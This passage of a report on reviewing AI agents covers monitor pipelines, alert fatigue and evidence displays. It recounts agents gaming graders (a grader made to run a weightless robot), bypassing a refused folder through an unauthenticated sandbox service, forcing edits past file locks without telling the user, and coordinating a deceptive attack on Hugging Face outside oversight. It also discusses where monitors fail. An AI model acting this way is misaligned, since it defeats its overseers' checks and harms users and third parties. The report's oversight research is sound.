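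Monitors might do better with evidence beyond the transcript. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged 40 sessions from only the task, the agent's transcript and the result. It missed 65% of the reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing. The missing evidence included the grading program's source code and records of whether an attempted hack had affected the score. But more evidence does not help every monitor. When Kezendirane gave the small monitor a list of what each action had changed, it wrongly flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures, up from 10.

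### When the stages miss the same cases

The example multiplied 90%, 90% and 80% to get 65%. That is correct only if each rate is measured on the harmful sessions that reach that stage. Testing each stage separately on the same 20 harmful sessions is easier, but multiplying the resulting rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose the monitor misses two sessions, the second stage misses two and the reviewers miss four. If these are eight different sessions, the whole chain catches 12. If both automated stages miss the same two sessions and the reviewers' four include those two, the chain catches 16.

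Shared blind spots make the chain's overall hit rate higher than the product of the stages' hit rates. They also make the overall rate harder to improve, because the second stage would discard the two extra sessions that a better monitor passed on. If agents begin to cause more harm of the kind that every stage misses, all three hit rates fall together.

The error is more dangerous when a company adds a second monitor as a backup and flags a session if either one triggers. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harmful sessions would together miss 1%, or one session every five days in the example. If both miss the same sessions, they still miss 10% together, or two sessions a day.

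The two stages can also raise false alarms on the same sessions. The second stage's 5% false-alarm rate has to hold for the harmless sessions that the monitor flagged, which are probably the most suspicious-looking ones. If the second stage keeps 30% of those sessions instead, reviewers get about 316 cases a day at a precision of 5%.

Shenoy and colleagues' auditors tended to miss the same flaws. Besides judging whether an attempt was sabotaged, they had to identify the particular flaws that the expert had introduced. Three to six people had the chance to find each flaw, and on average they missed it entirely 74% of the time. If their misses had been independent, a group of three would have missed 41% of the flaws and a group of six 16%. But 48% of the flaws were missed entirely by everyone who had the chance to find them.

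Kezendirane's two best detectors, the rules and Gemini, also both missed all 25 new sessions in which the agent inflated its score by completing extra orders that weren't part of the task. Neither the rules nor the monitors' instructions mentioned this method. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but didn't flag it. The small monitor flagged all 25 sessions, but every explanation it gave described something that hadn't happened. A reviewer who checked one of those explanations against the record might well dismiss a correct flag.

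Models from one company may share assumptions about what to suspect. In *How good are slop-vestigators?*, AI models investigated a swarm of agents using the traces it had left online. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the swarm came from a company's internal deployment, even when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic. METR noticed another shared weakness when it used AI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Hall and Thompson recount that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It would presumably tend to accept that a lock was merely faulty.

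Mixing different kinds of reviewer can reduce the overlap in what they find. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, one AI model fully identified two flaws that no person found even partially. Combining two human audits raised the average score for identifying flaws from 22% to 34%. That gain depends on someone being able to pick the right diagnosis from the two reports, which the study did not test.

### Which cases to read first

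If each of the example's 66 cases takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes more than 16 hours of work a day. Reviewers who have time for 30 cases and take them in random order would see about seven of the 16 harmful ones.

The obvious improvement is to rank cases by probability of harm. *RH-Detect* (2026) gets a suitable score by asking its detector how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the user would want the transcript flagged as reward hacking. Ranking by probability alone only requires the scores to be in the right order, but a company that wants to weigh them against other factors also has to check, for example, that about 70% of the cases scored 70 turn out to be real.

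Ranking by severity puts the worst possible outcomes first. Anthropic has used a model to grade flagged sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences. Lim and Neo's distinction between conduct and consequences is more useful for ordering a queue, because a blatant breach may already be harmless by the time anyone reviews it.

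The expected benefit of opening a case is the probability of harm, times the size of the harm, times the share of it that review could prevent. Ranking cases only by probability and severity leaves out what the reviewer can still change. In the three invented cases below, harm is measured in hours of repair.

| Case | Probability of harm | Repair if harmful | Share review could prevent | Expected saving |
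| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent forced an edit to a locked local draft | 90% | 2 hours | 100% | 1.8 hours |
| Agent is waiting to delete live customer data | 10% | 200 hours | 100% | 20 hours |
| Agent has uploaded private code to a public site | 60% | 400 hours | 5% | 12 hours |

Ranking by probability would put the locked draft first, and ranking by severity would put the upload first. Reviewing the pending deletion would prevent the most expected harm, although the deletion is probably harmless. Review time can also change the order. If the deletion takes an hour to examine and the upload takes 15 minutes, reviewing the upload prevents more expected harm per hour.

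*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training, where a stronger check can examine only some of a model's answers. The model learns from differences in reward among several answers to the same problem. If it cheats in every answer in a group and the check catches them all, the rewards fall equally and the model learns nothing from the check. The checks are more useful on groups where correcting a reward would change how the answers rank.

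Ranking only by preventable harm would push most finished sessions to the bottom, including the one with the locked file once its edit had been released. But reviewers need to see some of those sessions to discover that a model keeps treating locks as faults. A company could set aside part of each day to review them, along with a few randomly chosen unflagged sessions to help estimate what the monitor missed.

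## How a stream of alerts changes what reviewers notice

Reviewers who open 66 flagged sessions a day and find harm in 16 of them come to expect the next one to be harmless. The calculations above are mostly based on the assumption that reviewers recognise 80% of harmful cases. Experiments on alarms and on searches for rare objects suggest that this rate depends on what else is in the queue, and that it may fall when most sessions are harmless, even if the harmful ones are no harder to recognise.

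### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways people respond to a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, which for a reviewer means opening a flagged session and examining it properly. *Reliance* means relaxing while the alarm is silent, for example by leaving unflagged sessions unread. On this theory, false alarms weaken compliance, so people respond slowly or not at all, while missed events weaken reliance, so people spend time checking for themselves.

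Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the theory on 32 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its permitted range. The gauge did so 40 times in 80 trials of 30 seconds each. Three of the four groups had an aid that announced these failures aloud, and knew in advance whether and how it would err. The last column shows how well each group told failures from normal readings.

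| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Group's *d′* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 |

Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, but false alarms hurt performance more, and the students who received them did worse than those with no aid. These students acted on about 67% of all alarms, compared with 96% in the group with the perfect aid. They still acted on 93% of the real alarms, so most of the fall in *d′* came from acting on 35% of the false ones. If agent logs are as hard to read as that gauge, a stream of false flags could lead reviewers to find breaches that never happened as well as to overlook real ones.

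False alarms also weakened reliance, which Meyer's theory did not predict. Even before any alarm had sounded, students with the false-alarm aid followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. They had no reason to check it while the aid was silent, since the aid never missed a failure. Misses weakened only reliance. Dixon and colleagues describe a similar result from an eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. When false alarms were frequent, pilots looked more at the instruments the alarms monitored and less at their other tasks.

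Studies differ on whether false alarms reduce compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving simulations in which false alarms made drivers less willing to respond, or slower to respond to real dangers, and others in which compliance barely changed as false alarms increased.

The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of agent logs see many false alarms but rarely find out what the monitor missed. Their compliance may therefore fall while their reliance stays high, even if the monitor misses a lot.

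### Flags that show likelihood

A monitor that produces a score can show reviewers how likely harm is instead of just raising a flag. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested such graded alarms on people who had to follow a target and also judge whether a set of numbers contained a signal. A colour or a synthetic voice indicated how likely a signal was. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

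*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with on-off ones. People trusted graded alarms more, complied with them more often, and did better with them both at judging alerts and at a second task. Letting people check alerts against the raw data improved their judgements with either kind of alarm, but made them worse at the second task only when the alarms were on-off.

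Reviewers may stop taking low grades seriously. Suppose the example's 66 cases divide into 20 high-grade cases, 12 of them harmful, and 46 low-grade cases, four of them harmful. If reviewers now catch 90% of the harmful cases in the high-grade group but only half of those in the low-grade group, they catch about 13 in total, the same as before. They save time by skimming the low-grade cases, but the harmful ones they miss may be the kind that the monitor is worst at scoring.

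### Missing what rarely appears

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

One explanation is that rarity affects how much evidence people need before they call something a target and how long they search before giving up. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report them (*c* was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (*d′*) did not reliably change. The true effect on reluctance may be smaller, because small studies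 tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

The shift was also larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, since most of that feedback confirmed that no target was there. Reviewers who rarely get such feedback may be less affected. Their bias could also go the other way. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorting items without feedback widened a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who sees few real breaches might similarly begin to count trivial edits as breaches.

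Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects, and let ten of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a target | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
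| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers often realised just after responding that they had seen a tool. A small change to review software could help, by making the last closed case easy to reopen. However, in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect remained even when people could correct their answers.

Professional training doesn't reliably protect people either. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that the screeners also missed rare targets. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while people in their experiment spent less than three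 seconds on a picture.

Reading a flagged session for five minutes is more like radiology in this respect, while approving an agent's next command is more like the laboratory task. But none of these studies used agent logs. The evidence of a breach may be spread over several messages, none of which looks suspicious alone, so we can't use percentages from picture searches to predict how much reviewers would miss.

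Automated filtering ought to reduce the effect, because harmful sessions make up 24% of the example's queue but only 0.02% of all sessions. Some kinds of harm will still be very rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) studied people playing a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items to find. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees forced edits every day could similarly miss the only agent that year to copy data to an outside server.

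### Adding test cases

Adding known harmful cases to the queue can make harm seem less rare, and it lets a company measure how many of those cases reviewers catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. Only short runs of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, but these runs also caused more false alarms.

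Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by scattering the test cases throughout the task. Their participants looked for the letters T and O among similar shapes and received feedback only on the test cases. In an experiment with 32 people, the hit rate on ordinary cases rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling whichever target appeared most often in the test cases, but did not examine more shapes before giving up.

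In another of their experiments, the test cases never included one of the two letters, and people became no better at finding that letter. Test cases about locked files might therefore not help reviewers notice leaked data. A company would need test cases for each kind of harm it wanted reviewers to recognise, including kinds it has never seen.

The test cases also took time. Becker and colleagues added 50 to every 150 ordinary cases. At that ratio, the example's 66 cases would need 22 test cases, or almost two hours of extra reading at five minutes each. If the hit rate rose as much as in the experiment, reviewers would catch about one more harmful session a day. Spending the time on a second reading might work as well, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case.

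### Attention to unflagged activity

Flags direct reviewers' attention, and reviewers may look less carefully at unflagged behaviour. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study that varied the reliability of an automated aid. People noticed more of the aid's failures when it was less reliable, but they still noticed fewer than people working without an aid. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people who oversee very reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

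People can stay alert to what an aid misses, at least for a short time, though they may do another task less well. In Dixon and colleagues' study, students with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it didn't announce. But they knew it would miss failures, and they had only one gauge to check. The two groups with faulty aids, taken together, also followed the moving target less accurately than the group with no aid.

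In the example, the monitor leaves nearly 99,000 sessions unflagged, including two harmful ones, and no reviewer could check them all. Someone who read ten random unflagged sessions a day would come across a harmful one about once every 13 years. That person would soon expect to find nothing and, if the rare-target effect applies to logs, would probably miss the harmful session. Mixing unflagged sessions into the ordinary queue without labelling them would at least stop reviewers knowing which cases were almost certainly harmless.

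Rereading sessions that the second stage discarded would be more productive. It discards about 950 a day, two of which are harmful, so a reviewer who read ten a day would see a harmful one about every seven weeks. This could reveal errors in the second stage, but it would reveal nothing about the sessions that the monitor missed.

A similar problem can arise within a flagged session. If the tool highlights a command that unlocked a file, a reviewer may decide the command was harmless and close the case without noticing that the agent later uploaded the file.

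### Overridden alerts in medicine

*Alert fatigue* is a loose term for people's declining response to alerts when they receive too many. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined 3.5 years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. Their software gave reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

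Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

The researchers also followed six new reminders to see whether clinicians gradually stopped responding. Only responses to a flu-vaccination reminder peaked early and then declined, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated as the season went on. These results suggest that irrelevant and repeated alerts do more harm than familiarity does, although Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

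Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeat reminders for the same patient when they had overridden the first one, and 51.9% when they had accepted it. Habit could explain the difference, but so could a good reason that still applied, such as the patient not wanting a vaccine. The study did not assess whether the overrides were correct.

A high override rate alone therefore does not show that reviewers are ignoring alerts. Perfect reviewers would dismiss 76% of the example's queue, or 98% of the flags if there were no second stage. A reviewer who closed every case unread would dismiss 100%, which is hard to distinguish from 98% in a monthly report. To tell ignored alerts from correctly dismissed ones, a company has to check whether the reviewer examined the evidence and whether the dismissed case was harmless.

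Ancker and colleagues cite one small study that judged whether overrides were appropriate. The number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time was the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of drug warnings. This is closer to the evidence needed because it links irrelevant alerts to actual mistakes.

To reduce alert fatigue, Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeated alerts about the same patient. A review tool could similarly group flags from one agent about the same file, so that the reviewer makes one decision instead of ten. This would save time and make the pattern easier to see, but it could also hide an exception. If the owner approved the first nine edits and not the tenth, a reviewer who dismissed the whole group would miss the unapproved edit. The tool could avoid this by separating any flag that involved a new action, destination or permission, although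 reviewers would then have more cases to decide.

Removing irrelevant alerts may have only a modest effect. In one study that Ancker and colleagues describe, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* discusses other options, including alerts graded by importance, a required reason for overriding serious alerts, and software that learns which alerts to suppress. Each has proved workable in single-site studies. Requiring reasons takes reviewers' time, and software that learns from overrides could also learn to suppress alerts that people wrongly ignored.

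Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. Some staff disable alarms altogether, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*. In that review, 30 of the 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, while 14 reported positive ones.

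The effects that Ancker and colleagues found among clinicians may not be the same size among reviewers of agent logs. Clinicians usually know their patients and receive alerts while treating them. Reviewers often know nothing about the project when they open a case, and their main job is to judge the alert. They may therefore be less annoyed by interruptions but less able to recognise a false alarm.

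### Permission prompts and security alerts

AI coding agents produce a similar stream when they ask users to approve each action. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them.

The experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention, because approving one was always a mistake. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the decline, but the testers who got through that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

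Testers and Anthropic's automated check also tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Having the testers review every command alongside the check would have raised the hit rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. This may mean that people pay more attention to a few broad decisions than to many small ones. However, users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they are better at spotting dangerous plans. A plan also can't include actions the agent decides on later, such as unlocking a file after its first edit fails.

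Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission prompts at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. A company that relies on these prompts for live review should therefore count how often people see them, as well as how often they approve them.

The work of security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts about possible intrusions, is closer to reviewing agent logs. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that these analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout. Their article is an opinion piece, and the burnout figure does not measure how many intrusions analysts miss. Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that reviewers of AI agents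 need expertise in the agent's field, for example to judge whether an agent's rejection of a bank customer was defensible or discriminatory. Hiring more reviewers to shorten the queue would not necessarily add this expertise.

### Shorter shifts

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies showing that people can't sustain attention efficiently for hours. It also cites research in which people became worse at distinguishing rare signals the longer they worked. The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits this pattern and occurred entirely within single sessions.

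Shorter shifts might therefore help, but reviewers could still miss harm because it is rare. Fleck and Mitroff offered their participants a break after every 200 pictures, and those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest targets. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. Three reviewers could split the example's queue, which takes five and a half hours a day to read, into shifts of under two hours. But if one agent's sessions were divided among them, each reviewer might see only one forced edit, and none would notice that the agent kept making them.

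## Showing the evidence behind a flag

A reviewer with five minutes for a flagged session can't read every message closely, so the tool has to select what to show them. That selection can determine the verdict even if the tool never suggests one. In the locked-file session, only a few lines bear on whether the agent did wrong.

### From the full log to a few lines

A *raw log* is the complete record of messages, commands and results. The reviewer has to read all of it but doesn't have to rely on someone else's selection. In the locked-file session, the log includes the refusals, the removal of the second lock and the long silence afterwards. A tired reviewer could still scroll past a one-line error message between two screens of code.

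A *step-by-step trace* reduces the log to one line per action, often grouped under the steps of the agent's plan. The reviewer can read the session in a minute or two, but the agent often writes the descriptions. A trace of the locked-file session might list "restored write permission", "removed lock" and "updated file". Each line would be accurate, but together they would look like maintenance. If the tool collapsed all three under the heading "Edit the file", the reviewer would see only one successful step.

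A *timeline* puts events from several records in order. It could set the user's messages beside the agent's actions, so that the reviewer sees whether an approval came before or after the user learned of the lock. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose which events to include. In the 314 reward-hacking runs that *BenchShield* examined, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, after the agent had done legitimate work. A timeline that showed only the opening request and the final result would leave out both the attempt and the success.

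*Highlighting* marks passages in the full log, so reviewers spend less time searching and can scroll to the surrounding context. If an AI unlocks a file after a refusal, for example, the tool has to mark both the refusal and the unlock command. Developers run such commands every day, so the command looks suspicious only alongside the refusal.

A *summary with links* describes what happened in a few sentences, each linked to the lines that support it. It saves the most time on a single session. The reviewer can follow the links to check each sentence, but they don't help the reviewer find anything the summary omits.

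### How a missing refusal changes the verdict

Here are two invented summaries of the locked-file session:

- The user asked for a change to a file. The agent fixed a problem with the file's settings, made the change and carried on with the task.
- The user asked for a change to a file. The system refused the edit because the file was read-only. The agent restored write permission, and the system refused again. The agent removed another lock, made the change and did not tell the user.

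The shorter summary gives no sign that a protection existed, though each of its links would lead to a line that seems to support it. Lim and Neo's procedure starts by establishing that there was a protection, so a reviewer who relied on this summary would probably record the work as permitted and close the case. With the longer summary, the same reviewer would ask whether the user had authorised the unlocking and whether the agent thought the lock was a fault, and would probably record a breach or a mistake.

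Even the longer summary doesn't establish whether the user agreed. If the user never agreed, there is no line to link to. The tool could instead give every case the same set of fields, including one for the user's authorisation, and write "none found" in any field its search couldn't fill.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the July attack on Hugging Face, describes a real omission of this kind. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a description that made the change look harmless. METR had another AI agent write up the episode, but the write-up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a different AI agent to review the case, that agent answered that the write-up might have *overstated*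 the problem, because the other agents in the attack had approved the change.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before. They were looking for wrong results, not misconduct.

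In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart, list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The interface showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Together, the participants and the agent got the pizza wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve.

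In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items added to the cart and the participant believed the log, although the cart in the browser held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. Most participants found the trace too long or repetitive. The study tested only one interface, so it shows that people can miss errors even when they have a detailed trace, but not that a shorter display would help.

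Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three shorter displays by hand. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The *citation* display explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. The *specification* display was a checklist of the task's requirements, followed by the agent's assumptions. All three came with highlighted screenshots, and the full trace stayed available.

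Participants, eight of whom had taken part before, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
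| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification display had the best accuracy but took about a third longer than the others. However, each display had its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference. The figures for wrong answers also come from only 23 judgements per display, and the times include thinking aloud. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not ask for confidence ratings in this study, but they did ask people to rank the displays. On average, people liked the specification display best but thought the full trace would help them most in checking an answer.

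People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart emphasised that process most, and people who used it were the least accurate on wrong answers. A flowchart of the locked-file session could be just as misleading, because trying an edit, checking the settings, fixing the permissions and trying again is a sensible way to repair a fault.

For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the new interface and four with a version of the original trace. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

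| Measure | Original trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time, all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, all tasks | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Accuracy, all tasks | 72.9% | 77.1% |

People caught wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Their confidence also rose, most of all when they accepted a wrong answer. That last increase was the only one of these five differences whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and it barely did.

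Accuracy rose by only four percentage points. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when using the original trace. A company that judged the new interface by its users' speed and confidence would have thought it a success, although it did not help them catch more errors.

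One possible reason is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In the locked-file case, a tool that worked this way might tick "user authorised the change" because the agent had interpreted an earlier "go ahead" as authorisation. Participants also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

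Reviewers of flagged behaviour may respond differently, because they have to decide whether an agent had permission, which is often less clear-cut than the price of a ticket. An automated checklist could also contain mistakes that the handmade ones did not. Still, one finding seems directly useful to designers of review tools. Participants wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and which choices it had made without asking. For the locked file, a tool would show that the user never replied about the lock and that the agent chose to treat it as a fault.

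### What overseers ask for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) let people try an oversight task and then design an interface for it. The 12 participants were computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience, in four groups of three. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

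Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the model's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and many became frustrated or bored. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI, but fell back into old grading habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. The groups later thought it would be better to check selected answers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual ones, or those where harsh marking might make a student fail.

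In a second session, the groups drew their ideal interfaces on paper. They wanted four things from the work:

- a clear understanding of their role
- insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions
- a meaningful contribution to the result
- contact with colleagues and with the AI

All four groups included ways to sort or group answers. Some added highlights on the decisive parts of an answer, explanations of the AI's marking, or confidence scores, which come close to recommending a verdict. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it would encourage people to mark everything again. They also proposed a "Board of Shame", where graders could share strange or funny answers.

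Faas and colleagues did not test whether these designs helped anyone catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results give reason for caution, because their participants also liked features that did not improve their accuracy. Leaving out the accept button suits someone who samples many routine decisions, but a reviewer of flags has to close each case. Grouping and sharing would transfer more easily to flag review. If reviewers on different shifts each posted the forced edit they had seen, they might notice that one agent was responsible for all of them.

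### Records outside the transcript

A display can only show what its records contain. In *BenchShield*, Claude Opus 5 judged runs from little more than their transcripts and did worse than guessing, with an accuracy of 36%. Human reviewers might do better or worse with the same material.

Three annotators independently reviewed and labelled each of 456 runs, and the researchers then resolved their disagreements. The annotators could use the other records in this table as well as the transcript. The right-hand column lists what a reviewer of the locked file might be able to use in the same way.

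| Record | What it showed about cheating | Counterpart for the locked file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | What the agent attempted | The commands that changed the protection |
| Grading program's source code | Which attempts could affect the score | The program or rule that enforces the lock |
| Outcome record | Whether an attempt affected the score | The file's change history, and any release that included the edit |
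| Configuration | Whether the environment allowed the attempt | Who set the lock, and what access the agent had |

With the locked file, the reviewer would benefit most from knowing who set the lock and when. If the file's owner locked it the day before, the agent probably overrode a deliberate restriction. If an installer left it read-only years ago, the agent may have been right that the setting was a fault, although it still should have asked.

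Two runs in the collection show how incomplete a list of the agent's actions can be. In one, the agent had to write a program that made a simulated robot walk, jump and run. It wrote only the program it was supposed to submit, so its actions looked legitimate. But when the grading software ran the program, it altered the robot's physical model to make the robot almost weightless, so nearly any movement would pass. The evidence was in the program's code and in its earlier versions, one of which had fixed a fault in the tampering code.

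In the other run, the system refused an agent access to a protected folder. The agent then found that a service for managing its sandbox accepted requests without a password, and used the service to put its answer in a folder it had no permission to change. A later check rejected the answer, and the run scored zero. A reviewer who saw only the score would conclude that the agent had failed the task. The task's files would not have helped, because none of them mentioned the service.

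*BenchShield*'s full system was right about 96% of the runs it judged when it had records from the computing environment, but it gave no verdict on 18 of 144. The gap between 36% and 96% overstates the value of the extra records, because the two tests used different sets of runs and the full system also divided the work among several specialised AI auditors. Even so, the cases of the robot and the sandbox service show that some breaches are very hard to recognise from the agent's actions or the task's files alone.

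### Searching more transcripts than anyone can read

To find patterns across many sessions, reviewers need search and clustering, which tools such as Transluce's Docent provide. Search finds every transcript that contains a word or meets a description, and clustering groups similar transcripts. A search for "read-only" across a month of coding sessions could show that a model keeps forcing edits to locked files, without anyone having to open every session. It would miss sessions where the error message used other words. Clustering might catch those, but it might also put forced edits in a large group called "fixing file permissions", because the agents described both kinds of work the same way.

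METR's investigation shows how this works on a much larger scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why.

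OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This kind of search favours agents that took part in the attack over those that used the message board for something else. For the researchers' last visit, OpenAI searched for the message board's location instead and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300.

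To check this selection, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. With the extra material and time, they also corrected their misreading of "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages. They had thought it was a stage in a project, but on their last visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for one that had coordinated much of the others' work.

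The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the researchers had to estimate the times before they could draw a timeline. They checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

Most transcripts were far too long to read, and many ran to millions of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. METR used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, sort messages into categories and pick out passages for people to inspect. This work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

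The researchers checked what they could by hand, but individual messages were hard to interpret without context and the AI's reports were long and hard to follow, so they had to accept much of the analysis without verifying it. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

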